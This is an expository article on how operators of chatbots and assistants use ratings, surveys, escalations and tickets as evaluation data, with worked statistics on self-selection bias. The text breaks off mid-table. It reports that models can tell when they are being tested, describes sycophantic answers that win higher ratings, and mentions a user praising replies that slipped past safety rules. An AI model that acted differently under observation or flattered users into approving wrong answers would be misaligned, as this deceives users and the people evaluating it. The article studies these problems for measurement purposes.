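# User Ratings and Support Escalations as Evaluation Data for Deployed Chat Systems

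## What chat systems record about how well they did

A deployed chat system is a program in everyday use that answers people in writing. Customer-service bots handle orders, refunds and account questions for a single company, while general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude take whatever their users ask. The organisation that runs a system, called its operator, has far more conversations than its staff could read, so it learns about failures mostly from traces that users and support staff leave, such as a click on a thumbs-down button, a survey score, an irritated message, a request for a human, or a complaint filed weeks later. Operators use these traces as evaluation data, meaning evidence of how well the system works and material for testing its next version. Traces of the same conversation often conflict because they measure different things.

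### Conversations and their logs

A conversation is one continuous exchange between a user and the system. Many products call it a session and close it after a period of inactivity. It consists of turns, and each turn is everything one side sends before the other replies. A turn may contain several messages, since customers tend to type a request in fragments. *CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test set made from cloud-computing support cases, merged such runs of customer messages into single turns.

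Most conversations go well beyond one question and one answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant at Google, followed 372 users for nine weeks and counted about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 turns, or 5.7 turns per conversation. Longer conversations make feedback harder to interpret because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one reply, though the user's problem spans the whole conversation. The reply that went wrong may have come several turns before the user clicked.

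The log stores the timestamped text of both sides of the conversation. If the system can also take actions, the log includes each call to a tool (a function that, for example, looks up an order or issues a refund) and the result of each call.

### Evaluation cases, and why operators take them from real use

An evaluation case is a fixed input with a stated criterion of success. Developers run it against each new version of the system, and a grader decides whether the output passes. The grader can be a rule in code, a person, or another language model, called an LLM judge. A collection of cases is an evaluation set. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" for a case and "suite" for a set.

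*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, evaluated its support bot. The bank took samples from real support conversations about card delivery. Three operations analysts labelled each sample pass or fail and wrote down why, and the bank used the majority verdict. The team then tuned LLM judges to reproduce the analysts' verdicts. Each of the five criteria, which included whether the bot had checked the delivery data, had between 90 and 888 labelled samples.

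Anthropic argues against relying on invented test cases. It says that a team without tests waits for complaints, reproduces the fault by hand, fixes it and hopes that nothing else broke. It suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures. It advises teams with a live product to look in their bug tracker and support queue, so that the set reflects what users do.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives further reasons, which apply even to a team with plenty of invented tests. Test writers miss failures that nobody has thought of. They also favour situations where trouble has already occurred, so the failure rate on their tests may be a poor guide to ordinary traffic. And models can often tell when someone is testing them, which may change how they behave. As a remedy, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating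 Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking conversations from an earlier model, with identifying details removed, keeping the opening part of each, and having the new model write the next reply. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort tests from real use, the model labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests, compared with close to 100% for conventional test sets.

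A set of real conversations can still be unrepresentative. OpenAI also maintains a set called Production Benchmarks, built around production examples that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that error rates on the set do not represent average traffic. The same must be true of any set an operator builds from complaints.

### The channels

Operators get feedback from ratings, escalations, and analysts' reading of the logs. A rating is a judgement that the user gives when asked or by pressing a button. An escalation passes a user's problem from the chat system to a person, and is called a handoff if that person takes over the conversation within the chat. A support ticket is a case that a user opens with support staff, with its own record of diagnosis and resolution. Implicit feedback is evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what users write or do without being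 asked for a rating.

| Channel | What triggers it | Who provides it | What it attaches to | When it arrives | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs button | The user decides to click | The user | One reply | Within seconds or minutes | Up or down, sometimes a comment, often the conversation |
| Post-chat survey | The chat ends or staff close the ticket | Users who choose to answer | A conversation or a ticket | Minutes to days later | A score, sometimes a comment |
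| Implicit feedback | Whatever the user writes or does next | The user, unasked; an analyst or model interprets it | A turn or a conversation | The next turn or the end of the session | Thanks, complaints, rephrased questions, silence |
| Handoff | The user asks for a person, or a rule transfers the chat | The user or the system | A conversation, from a given turn | During the chat | The chat so far and what the human agent did next |
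| Support ticket | The user contacts support staff | The user, then a support agent | A problem, perhaps over several conversations | Hours to weeks later | Description, screenshots, checks, diagnosis, resolution |
| Bug report or public complaint | Someone thinks the fault deserves attention | A user, an employee or an onlooker | A fault, often with no link to a log | Days to months later | An account of the fault, perhaps a screenshot |

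Some products collect most of these together. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* documents the analytics page of Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own bots. The page shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual replies, a satisfaction score out of five from an end-of-session survey, an AI estimate of users' sentiment in a sample of sessions, and an outcome for each session in which the user engaged with the bot.

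Small settings determine who receives a survey and when. Zendesk, which sells support-desk software, sends its survey by default 24 hours after staff mark a ticket as solved. Microsoft's *Measuring copilot outcomes* describes a survey that appears only after the bot has confirmed success, so customers who give up halfway never see it.

What a reviewer can learn from a rating depends on what the operator stored with it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a Claude user rates a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company keeps the entire conversation for up to five years. It does not keep the raw content of connected sources such as Google Drive, so a reviewer may lack the document that the answer drew on. Anthropic also separates the feedback from the user's identity and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy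 but prevents reviewers from matching a thumbs-up to a later complaint from the same person.

Tickets contain much more information. The cases Yu and colleagues used run from the customer's first question to the confirmed solution and include the tool calls and their results. Of the 1,500 main cases, 51.4% include at least one image, typically a screenshot. The handoff record has no entry for under-escalation, which is when the system keeps a conversation that should have gone to a person.

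### A wrong answer about headphones

Suppose a customer asks a shop's bot how long she has to return a pair of headphones once she has opened the box. The bot tells her 60 days, but the shop's policy allows only 30. She is pleased, clicks thumbs-up and leaves. On day 45 she tries to return the headphones, and the shop refuses.

| Day | Channel | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thumbs button | Thumbs-up on the reply with the 60-day limit |
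| 0 | Implicit feedback | "Ok thanks", then silence |
| 0 | Post-chat survey | Sent, no answer |
| 0 | Handoff | None |
| 45 | Support ticket | The customer describes the refusal and attaches a screenshot of the bot's answer |
| 47 | Support ticket | A support agent finds the conversation in the log, compares it with the policy and traces the error to an outdated help page |
| 47 | Bug report | The agent reports the page to the team that runs the bot |

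For 45 days, everything on record about the headphones conversation was favourable. Intercom, which sells a customer-service bot called Fin, counts a conversation as a confirmed resolution when the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and as an assumed resolution when the customer leaves without asking for more help. By these rules the headphones conversation is a confirmed resolution, and it would still have counted as an assumed one if the customer had typed nothing. Microsoft has a category similar to assumed resolution, called "resolved implied", for sessions that time out with nothing left pending.

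A count of repeat contacts might also have missed the error. A repeat contact (some papers call it a retrial) is the same user coming back about the same problem within a set period. If a shop sets that period at seven days, or even 30, it will record a new and unrelated problem when the customer comes back on day 45. In the meantime, the bot may have promised 60 days to everyone else who asked.

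### Approval, correctness and resolution

The customer approved of an answer that was wrong and that left her with headphones she could not return. Her approval was sincere, but she could judge only whether the reply was quick, clear and welcome. She had not read the policy that determined whether the answer was correct, and whether her problem was solved depended on what happened at the returns desk after day 0.

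Researchers who evaluate dialogue systems distinguish perceived success from actual success. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023) reviews 122 studies and groups their measures under headings that include performance and efficiency, task success, and user experience. The distinction between perceived and actual also applies to time. In a study of patients that the review cites, perceived waiting time predicted satisfaction better than actual waiting time.

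Customer approval and case resolution don't always rise together in live use. Nubank tracks a self-service rate, the proportion of sessions in which customers complete their case with the bot without asking for a human. It also asks customers after a support contact whether they would recommend the service, and calculates a transactional net promoter score by subtracting the percentage of detractors from the percentage of promoters. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test in which the bank replaced the language model inside its card-support bot. Self-service rose by 8.82 percentage points, but the survey score showed no detectable change (−1.21 points, 95% confidence interval −3.97 to 1.55). When the same bot took over from a narrower predecessor, both measures rose, self-service by 4.90 points and the survey score by 36.69.

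Gupta and colleagues point out that an operator can usually raise a bot's satisfaction score, but lower its self-service rate, by having it send hard cases and frustrated customers straight to human staff. The self-service rate is also only a proxy for resolution, since the headphones customer, too, left without asking for a human.

Correctness and resolution can also differ. For Yu and colleagues, a correct solution that arrives only after a long and tedious exchange is a failure from the customer's point of view. Conversely, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a simulated flight-booking test by the written criterion because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the user a better solution than the test's designers had planned for. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A bot may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends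 on whether the reservation exists in the database.

Complaints, like praise, need careful interpretation. A user may complain because the system refused a request or because a badly worded question got a poor answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) treats both as explanations to rule out before an analyst takes negative feedback as a sign of bad output.

Some measures combine several signals into one. Microsoft's *Analyze your copilot's customer satisfaction metrics (preview)* describes an earlier preview of Copilot Studio that classed a session as dissatisfied if it was abandoned, was escalated to a live agent, had a survey score of two stars or less, included two or more requests to rephrase, or showed negative overall sentiment. A customer who asked for a human because the bot had correctly told him that only staff could close his account would have been counted the same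 way as one who gave a single star to a wrong answer. An operator who saw the number of dissatisfied sessions rise would therefore learn very little about what to fix.

### Coverage, precision, recall and self-selection

An operator needs a standard to judge a channel against. A failure is a conversation that a qualified reviewer, seeing the whole record, would judge wrong or needlessly unresolved. By this definition, the headphones conversation is a failure even though it received a thumbs-up.

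Suppose the shop's bot has 1,000 conversations in a week and 100 of them fail. Users rate 30 of the conversations, giving 20 a thumbs down and 10 a thumbs up.

Coverage is the share of all conversations on which a channel says anything. Here it is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%.

Precision is the share of a channel's flagged conversations that are failures. If reviewers read the 20 conversations with a thumbs-down and find 12 failures, the precision of the thumbs-down is 60%. The other eight might come from customers who disliked a policy the bot stated correctly.

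Recall is the share of all failures that a channel flags. The thumbs-down caught 12 of 100 failures, so its recall was 12%. Recall is the harder figure to get in practice because clicks don't show the total number of failures. To estimate that total, someone has to read a sample of the conversations that nobody flagged.

Self-selection means that users decide for themselves whether to give feedback, so those who give it differ from those who don't. In the example, two thirds of the clicks are thumbs-down, though only a tenth of the conversations failed. If the headphones conversation is the one failure among the ten thumbs-ups, then users clicked in 13 of the 100 failures and 17 of the 900 other conversations, which makes them about seven times as likely to click when the bot had failed. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems, but the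 skew can run the other way in a product where contented users do most of the clicking. Collecting more of the same clicks does not remove the skew. With ten times the traffic and the same habits, the shop would have 300 ratings, and two thirds would still be thumbs-down.

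## How few conversations are rated, and by whom

The shop in the last example received ratings on 3% of its conversations. Real products get about as many, or fewer.

Developers using the Google coding assistant studied in *Reading Between the Lines* rated about 200 of 36,000 turns. The low figure isn't due to newcomers, because the sample included only people who had made more than ten requests in the nine weeks. *From Metrics to Meaning* (Zhao, Patterson and colleagues) reports that users of a production chatbot at Amazon rated fewer than 5% of its responses. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions of a mainstream Chinese assistant.

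| Product | Unit | Rated | Rate | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google coding assistant | Turns | About 200 of 36,000 | 0.6% | Not given |
| Google coding assistant | Conversations | About 120 of 6,300 | 2% | Not given |
| Amazon chatbot, February | Responses | 58 of 1,413 | 4.1% | 10 up, 48 down |
| Amazon chatbot, March | Responses | 212 of 6,616 | 3.2% | 31 up, 181 down |
| Chinese assistant | Sessions | 65 of 40,000 | 0.16% | Dislikes only |

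These rates are not directly comparable. The Google figure more than triples when counted per conversation instead of per turn. It would have risen further if each rating had come from a different conversation, but rated conversations had 1.7 ratings on average. The Chinese figure excludes likes and comes from users who volunteered their logs for research. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives a range of 0.5% to 5% for production systems, citing an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote.

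A score based on few ratings is imprecise. If users rate 2% of conversations, a bot with 1,000 conversations a week collects 20 ratings. If 15 of those are thumbs-up, the score is 75%, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. Collecting more ratings narrows that margin but doesn't correct the bias that comes from users choosing whether to rate.

### Why users do not click

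The Google researchers attribute the low rate to a lack of motivation, since a developer in the middle of a task has no reason to stop and rate the tool. Hong and colleagues similarly argue that a click adds almost nothing to the task and brings the user little immediate benefit.

The design of feedback tools makes the problem worse. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) compares how 32 products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and six eBay features, collect feedback on generative AI. The recurring faults were tools that users had trouble finding, unclear wording, and little attention to what users get out of giving feedback. The study, a collaboration with eBay, also describes user feedback as a representative way to monitor a system. Such feedback may well be more representative than the opinions of paid annotators, because it comes from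 real users with real tasks, but that doesn't mean the few users who give it are representative of the rest.

*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of users' reasons. The researchers interviewed 16 people for half an hour each about what goes wrong in conversations with AI assistants and what they do about it. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, including schoolteachers and retired people, mostly used assistants for everyday questions. The interviews dealt mainly with feedback that people type into the chat, so they provide only indirect evidence about rating buttons.

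Ten of the 16 users complained that the assistant lost track of the task. They usually rephrased the request, started a new chat, switched to another assistant or finished the job themselves, and few explained the fault. "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it," one said. Several of the inexperienced users had not known they could give feedback.

The researchers sorted the obstacles with the help of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, which ask speakers to be relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative. Each of the four barriers they describe has a part played by the assistant and a part played by the user:

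- **Common ground.** The assistant drifts away from the goal, and the user gives up or starts again.
- **Verifiability.** The assistant invents facts or sources. Checking takes effort, so the user settles for a quick look.
- **Communication.** The assistant apologises and repeats itself without asking what the user meant. The user can tell that something is wrong but struggles to put it into words.
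- **Informativeness.** The assistant does too little or too much, and the user replies with something as bare as "try again".

Two of these barriers also affect ratings. People who abandon a conversation in disgust may never look at the thumbs-down button, so some of the worst failures go unrated. People who don't check an answer can only rate how it looks.

As a remedy, the team built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface modelled on ChatGPT. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, compare two versions side by side, or ask the model how it had interpreted their feedback. They could also open a panel of model-generated questions about what they wanted, choose from ready-made instructions, and get suggestions for improving a message before sending it.

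Twenty people then did two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT. With FeedbackGPT, 58% of feedback messages referred to the goal, up from 32% with ChatGPT, and 91% named a specific change, up from 66%. Message length rose from 242 to 585 characters. Clarity did not improve measurably, and neither did the participants' ratings of their own productivity or of the finished text. Nine of the 20 still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was on them.

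Better tools, then, can get more useful comments from people who already comment. The experiment could not test whether better tools would get more people to comment, because everyone in it had come to spend an hour correcting drafts.

### What happens when someone asks

Asking users directly for feedback raises the rate far more than a better button is likely to. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of an AI agent for clinical genetics in which researchers asked participants to file feedback after each completed analysis. They received 96 submissions for 111 conversations (86.5%), and no participant's rate fell below 66.7%. Because one analysis could span several conversations, the researchers treat the ratio as a cautious lower bound on coverage.

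When users are asked for feedback, they don't have to find a rating button or know that it exists, and asking after the task avoids interrupting it. But the participants in the genetics trial had also joined a study whose procedure included giving feedback, which a shop's customers have not agreed to do. The response rate for a post-chat survey should therefore fall somewhere between the rates for the genetics trial and a thumbs button.

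Prompting users for ratings also helps only to the extent that the prompt reaches all of them. A survey like Microsoft's doesn't reach all users, because it is shown only after a confirmed success.

### How the score depends on who clicks

A short calculation shows what self-selection does to a score. Take N conversations, and let s be the share that left the user satisfied. Satisfied users click with probability r and always choose thumbs-up. Dissatisfied users are k times as likely to click, so their probability is kr, and they always choose thumbs-down. The operator receives Nsr thumbs-ups and N(1 − s)kr thumbs-downs, and the observed positive share is

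p = Nsr / (Nsr + N(1 − s)kr) = s / (s + (1 − s)k).

N and r both cancel, so a button that 1% of users press gives the same score as one that 10% press if k is the same. If k is 1, the score is right on average, however few people click.

Rearranging the formula shows that the true ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users is k times the observed ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down. If 75% of ratings are thumbs-up, the observed ratio is three to one.

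| k | Satisfied users per dissatisfied user | True satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 9 | 90% |
| 6.3 | 18.9 | 95% |

A dashboard figure of 75% could therefore come from a product that disappoints two users in five or from one that disappoints one in twenty. The value of k can also fall below 1 when satisfied regular users give most of the ratings, or when frustrated users leave without rating, as many of the people interviewed did.

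An operator can set limits on true satisfaction without guessing k. Suppose 2% of users leave a rating and 75% of those ratings are positive. Satisfied raters make up 1.5% of all users, and the other 98% could have felt either way, so true satisfaction could be anywhere from 1.5% to 99.5%. If 86.5% of users had left a rating, with the same 75% positive, the limits would be about 65% and 78%. A high response rate is valuable mainly because it leaves few users whose satisfaction is unknown.

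All of this concerns satisfaction, so even a perfect correction for k would not have exposed the wrong answer about the headphones.

### A year of Claude ratings

Amazon's raters were mostly unhappy, giving a thumbs-up in 41 of 270 ratings (15%) over the two months. Ratings of Claude look mostly positive. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether conversations with Claude may distort users' beliefs and choices, analysed 563,612 rated interactions, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up.

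If the two products satisfied their users equally well, Amazon's k would have to be about 22 times Claude's. Clicking habits alone are unlikely to explain a difference that large. The products probably also differ in quality, or in how hard their users' questions are, but the ratings cannot show how much of the gap comes from each.

Comparing a product with its own past seems safer. In the Claude data, the monthly share of positive ratings was 75.7% in October 2024, fell to 72.8% in December, and reached 83.7% in July 2025 and again in October 2025. Nearly every monthly figure is based on about 42,857 ratings, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.2 points, so chance cannot explain the eight-point rise over the year.

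The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down grew by a factor of only 1.65 over that year. Claude may have got better, but a modest change in who clicks would be enough to produce that increase. If true satisfaction had stayed at 90% throughout, a fall in k from 2.9 to 1.75 would account for the whole rise. If k had instead stayed at 3, satisfaction would have risen by only 3.6 points, from 90.3% to 93.9%.

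The mix of raters can shift too. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that software development made up a declining share of the rated interactions. They suggest that as models improve, users have fewer basic failures to report, so other kinds of conversation take up more of the sample. Such a shift can change the overall score even if the answers stay the same. Suppose 65% of programmers' ratings are thumbs-up, compared with 85% of everyone else's. If programmers supply half of the ratings, the overall figure is 75%. If their share drops to a quarter, it rises to 80%.

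The researchers warn against comparing absolute rates in the rated data with rates in general traffic, but they consider trends within the rated data informative. Trends in the positive share are informative only while k and the mix of raters stay constant. A new button design, a new group of customers or a widely disliked update can change either.

Operators can catch some of these shifts by tracking thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs separately, each per 1,000 conversations. If thumbs-ups go from 10 to 20 per 1,000 in a product that already satisfied most of its users, satisfaction cannot have doubled, so satisfied users must have become more willing to click. This check cannot be done with the Claude table because the researchers drew nearly the same number of ratings from each full month.

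### Why reweighting does not repair it

Whether an analyst can correct for missing ratings depends on why they are missing. If a faulty server deleted ratings at random, the remaining ones would still be a fair sample. If customers with refund questions clicked more often than customers with delivery questions, but clicking had nothing to do with satisfaction within either group, the analyst could correct for this by weighting each group by its share of the traffic. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value, even among people with the same recorded traits. Thumbs ratings are missing not at random because whether a user clicks depends on how satisfied that user was. Morandi and Viswanathan take the idea from research on recommender systems, including a 2009 paper by Marlin and Zemel on ratings that are not missing at random.

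A made-up example shows where reweighting fails. A bot has 10,000 delivery conversations and 10,000 refund conversations, and refund customers are twice as likely to click a rating. k is 3 in both groups.

| | Delivery | Refunds | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Thumbs-down | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Observed positive share | 57% | 33% | 40% |

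Weighting the two topics equally, to match their traffic, corrects for the excess of refund ratings and raises the estimate from 40% to 45%. The remaining 25-point error arises because dissatisfied customers rate more often within each topic, which no choice of topic weights can correct.

Morandi and Viswanathan found the same pattern in a larger simulation. They took 20,000 AI answers that GPT-4 had scored, counted scores of seven or more out of ten as good, grouped the answers by topic, and dropped the roughly half that fit no topic. They then simulated ratings, giving each topic its own click rate and making dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to click. The true share of good answers was 62.5%, but the raw ratings gave 26.2% and reweighting by topic gave 37.9%. When they removed the extra clicking by dissatisfied users and left only the differences between topics, the reweighted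 estimate was within 0.2 percentage points of the true share.

For each topic, an operator knows how many ratings came in and what share were positive, but not the true satisfaction rate or the separate click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The two known numbers aren't enough to determine the three unknowns, so many combinations of satisfaction and click rates fit the ratings equally well.

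The pair address this by supplying rough assumptions about click rates. Their model then estimated 54.8%, with an interval from 37.6% to 72.0%, and its interval contained the true value in all 50 simulated runs. The test was easy, though, because they assumed that satisfied users click about 7% of the time, which is the midpoint of the 2% to 12% range from which the simulation drew that rate.

Operators do not know their own midpoint, so the paper recommends that they set k to the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up on their dashboard. This amounts to assuming that half of all users are satisfied, so the formula above gives 50% whatever the ratings were. The paper's response is that the assumptions are loose enough to absorb the error, but the starting point still provides no information about the product.

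Survey analysts often use raking, which adjusts respondents' weights until the sample matches the user population on several traits at once. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) applies it to voluntary user surveys, with the aim of measuring or even entirely removing the sampling bias. Raking can remove only the bias that the chosen traits account for. The same study found that many highly satisfied users left negative comments, probably because they hoped someone would fix the problem. That hope is a strong reason to answer a survey, but it is rarely recorded as a user trait.

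### Predicting the ratings nobody gave

Zhao and colleagues at Amazon tried to fill the gap with predicted ratings. They used a surrogate index, a method from economics that estimates an outcome that is hard to observe from measures that are easy to collect. A language model scored chatbot responses from zero to one on six qualities, such as whether the response stuck to its sources and whether it covered every part of the question. The researchers used the rated responses to learn how these scores relate to thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They then predicted ratings for a much larger set of responses and compared the predictions before and after a chatbot update.

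The method assumes that, among responses with equal scores, whether the user clicked is unrelated to whether the user was satisfied. Self-selection breaks this assumption. A model trained on people who click predicts what such people would have clicked. The damage is smaller if k is the same for every kind of response, because the predictions are then all too low or all too high but keep their order, and a comparison of two versions can still show which is better.

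The method also requires that only the chatbot changed between the two periods. The versions ran in different months, and the number of questions more than quadrupled from February to March, so new users with new questions may well have arrived along with the update. The researchers argue that the assignment was as good as random because users did not choose their version, but that does not rule out a change in who was asking or what they asked.

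| Questions | Change estimated from ratings alone | Change estimated from predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The theme that the update targeted | −0.362 (200 responses) | −0.029 (1,264 responses) |
| All themes | +0.164 (134 responses) | −0.059 (3,302 responses) |

On the targeted theme, both estimates show a decline, but the predicted decline is less than a tenth as large. Across all themes, the two estimates have opposite signs. The researchers interpret both differences as bias in the ratings that the predictions correct. A weak prediction model would also produce small changes, because its predictions stay close to the average for every response. The paper does not report how accurately the model predicts ratings it has not seen, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

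The team later used the method before a release. They had a revised version answer the same questions and predicted a rise of 0.029, but they report no live ratings to compare with the prediction. The method seems a reasonable way to rank candidate versions for a proper test, but it gives only an unchecked estimate of what silent users think.

### Asking at random, and asking again

To learn about users who do not leave ratings, the operator can pick conversations at random and ask those users for a rating, however the conversation ended. Users who left partway through need a message later because they will not see a pop-up at the end. With random selection, ratings no longer come only from users who volunteer them, although users can still ignore the request.

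To test whether willingness to answer is linked to satisfaction, the operator can randomly show half of the chosen users a plain request and the other half a more prominent one. If the prominent request brings in more answers and a different share of positive ones, the two are linked, unless the request itself changed users' mood.

Following up with non-raters corrects the error that remains. Suppose 75% of a shop's thumbs ratings are positive. The shop asks 1,000 randomly chosen customers for a rating, and 400 answer, 84% of them positively. It then randomly picks 60 of the 600 who didn't answer and telephones them until all have replied. Of these 60, 54 (90%) are satisfied. Since the 60 represent all 600, the estimate is 0.4 × 84% + 0.6 × 90%, or 87.6%.

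With that figure, the shop can calculate k, which is about 2.4, with a range of roughly 1.6 to 4 from sampling error. The shop can use this value to interpret its ordinary thumbs ratings until the button, the customers or the bot changes enough to require a new measurement.

Morandi and Viswanathan recommend a cheaper check, which is to have people judge a small set of conversations and compare the results with the corrected ratings. The set should be drawn at random from all conversations. Some of the gap may arise because reviewers judge quality while users report satisfaction, regardless of which users left ratings.

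Some customers will never answer the phone. If ten of the 60 could not be reached and 45 of the other 50 were satisfied, the shop could calculate the estimate twice, counting the missing ten first as dissatisfied and then as satisfied. This would give 78.6% and 88.6%. Sampling error aside, both are above the 75% from the thumbs ratings, so unhappy customers in this shop are more likely to click.

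## What a thumbs-up or thumbs-down says about an answer

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how one person felt about a reply at one moment, and its value as evidence depends on how much of the reply that person could judge. Even if every customer of the shop rated every reply, and the operator no longer had to worry about who clicks, the headphones customer would still have given a thumbs-up to a wrong answer.

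### What users can see and what they cannot check

Most users can tell whether a reply is quick, clear and welcome, but not whether it follows the company's policy or matches the records the bot looked up. They also can't see the reply a better system would have written, so they can compare the answer only with what they expected.

A rating is better evidence that an answer was correct when the user can check the answer, and how easily she can do so depends on the product. *Evaluating AI Agents at Production Scale* (Kryzhanouski, 2025) describes Rork, a service that builds mobile apps from written requests. Rork's users can open the app and see whether it crashes. Someone who asks an assistant to translate a letter into a language she doesn't read can't check the translation that way. Customer service mostly falls in between, because a customer can confirm that a refund has arrived, but only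 days after she rated the answer.

The reply a user rates may not be the one that went wrong. Suppose a customer has two open orders and the bot picks the wrong one in its second reply, then gives accurate delivery dates for that order in the next two. When the customer points out the mix-up, the bot apologises, and she clicks thumbs-down on the apology. A reviewer who reads only that reply will find it polite and truthful, and an evaluation case built from it would penalise the bot for apologising. To find the error, the reviewer has to read back to the second reply. In their study of Claude ratings, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed every turn up to the rated message and treated the click as a rating of the whole conversation. This method includes the turns that led to a bad rating but doesn't identify which reply the user meant.

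### Delay, length and unwelcome answers

Ratings also depend on things unrelated to whether the answer is right. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing or advice tasks with the same assistant, built on GPT-4o. Each person was randomly assigned a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every reply began to appear, after which the text ran at the same speed for everyone. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the output as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20. Participants tended to interpret the pause as the AI deliberating, though long waits sometimes frustrated them or made them doubt the system's reliability.

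In other settings, slowness lowers ratings. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that delays reduced people's trust in virtual agents and their willingness to keep talking to them. Most participants said they would use the fastest system, and they rejected the slowest. Expectations probably explain the difference, since a pause seems natural before a drafted article but awkward mid-conversation. Either way, an operator who changes the model and its speed in the same release won't know which change affected the ratings.

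Length could also raise or lower a rating. A long reply may look thorough to one customer but make it harder for another to find the one date they need. Long replies also take more effort to check, so customers may be less likely to notice the errors in them and give a thumbs-down. An operator can test for an effect of length by comparing the ratings of long and short replies that reviewers judged equally correct.

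Judging answers only by users' reactions can count a correct refusal as a failure and a safety breach as a success. When a bot rightly refuses a refund on day 45, the customer may click thumbs-down on a reply that any reviewer would pass. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reproduces a logged conversation in which a user responds positively after getting an assistant to give answers that its safety rules should have blocked.

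Other complaints concern something the user never asked for. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a person who requests a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan. They used a language model to sort complaints from logged conversations, and it classified 47.9% as containing something useful that should apply to everyone asking the same question. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these classifications and marked 86.1% as correct. Many of the remaining complaints presumably reflect one person's wishes. An operator who turned every complaint into an evaluation case would therefore be testing the bot on some preferences that users had not yet stated.

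### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Some of these influences are random errors, meaning that they are unrelated to the answer. One customer hits the wrong button on a small screen, and another is in a bad mood that has nothing to do with the bot. Over many ratings, these errors don't favour one version of the bot over another. Systematic error pushes ratings the same way whenever a certain kind of answer appears, so collecting more ratings doesn't remove it.

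Suppose the shop has two versions of its bot, and every customer rates the answer they get. Version A is right 80% of the time and version B 75%. Customers click the wrong button one time in ten. If they could always tell a right answer from a wrong one, A would get a thumbs-up on 74% of its answers and B on 70%. The misclicks would shrink the gap from five points to four, but A would still be rated higher.

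Customers can't always recognize a mistake, though. Suppose they notice half of A's mistakes but only a fifth of B's, because B tends to tell people what they hope to hear, such as that they have 60 days to return an item. A now scores 82% and B 86%, although each makes the same mistakes as before.

| Ratings per version | If customers notice every mistake | If customers miss the mistakes they like |
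|---|---|---|
| 100 | A ahead by 4 points, ± 12 | B ahead by 4 points, ± 10 |
| 10,000 | A ahead by 4 points, ± 1.2 | B ahead by 4 points, ± 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | A ahead by 4 points, ± 0.1 | B ahead by 4 points, ± 0.1 |

With 100 ratings per version, the operator can't tell which bot is better in either case. With 10,000, the margin of error is small, but in the right-hand column the operator would confidently draw the wrong conclusion.

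An A/B test would make the two groups of customers alike by assigning them to the two versions at random, but both groups would still miss the mistakes they like. The operator needs a check that doesn't depend on customers' approval, such as having reviewers compare a sample of answers with the shop's policy. The sample has to be fairly large, because even with 1,000 reviewed answers from each version, the margin of error on the true five-point difference would be about 3.7 points.

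### How people rate answers that agree with them

Version B is invented, but experiments have found that people do rate agreeable answers more highly. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with its users too readily or to flatter them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

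In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute adapted from an online forum, where readers had voted that the person asking was in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a live model that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. Everyone answered the survey questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one.

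| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
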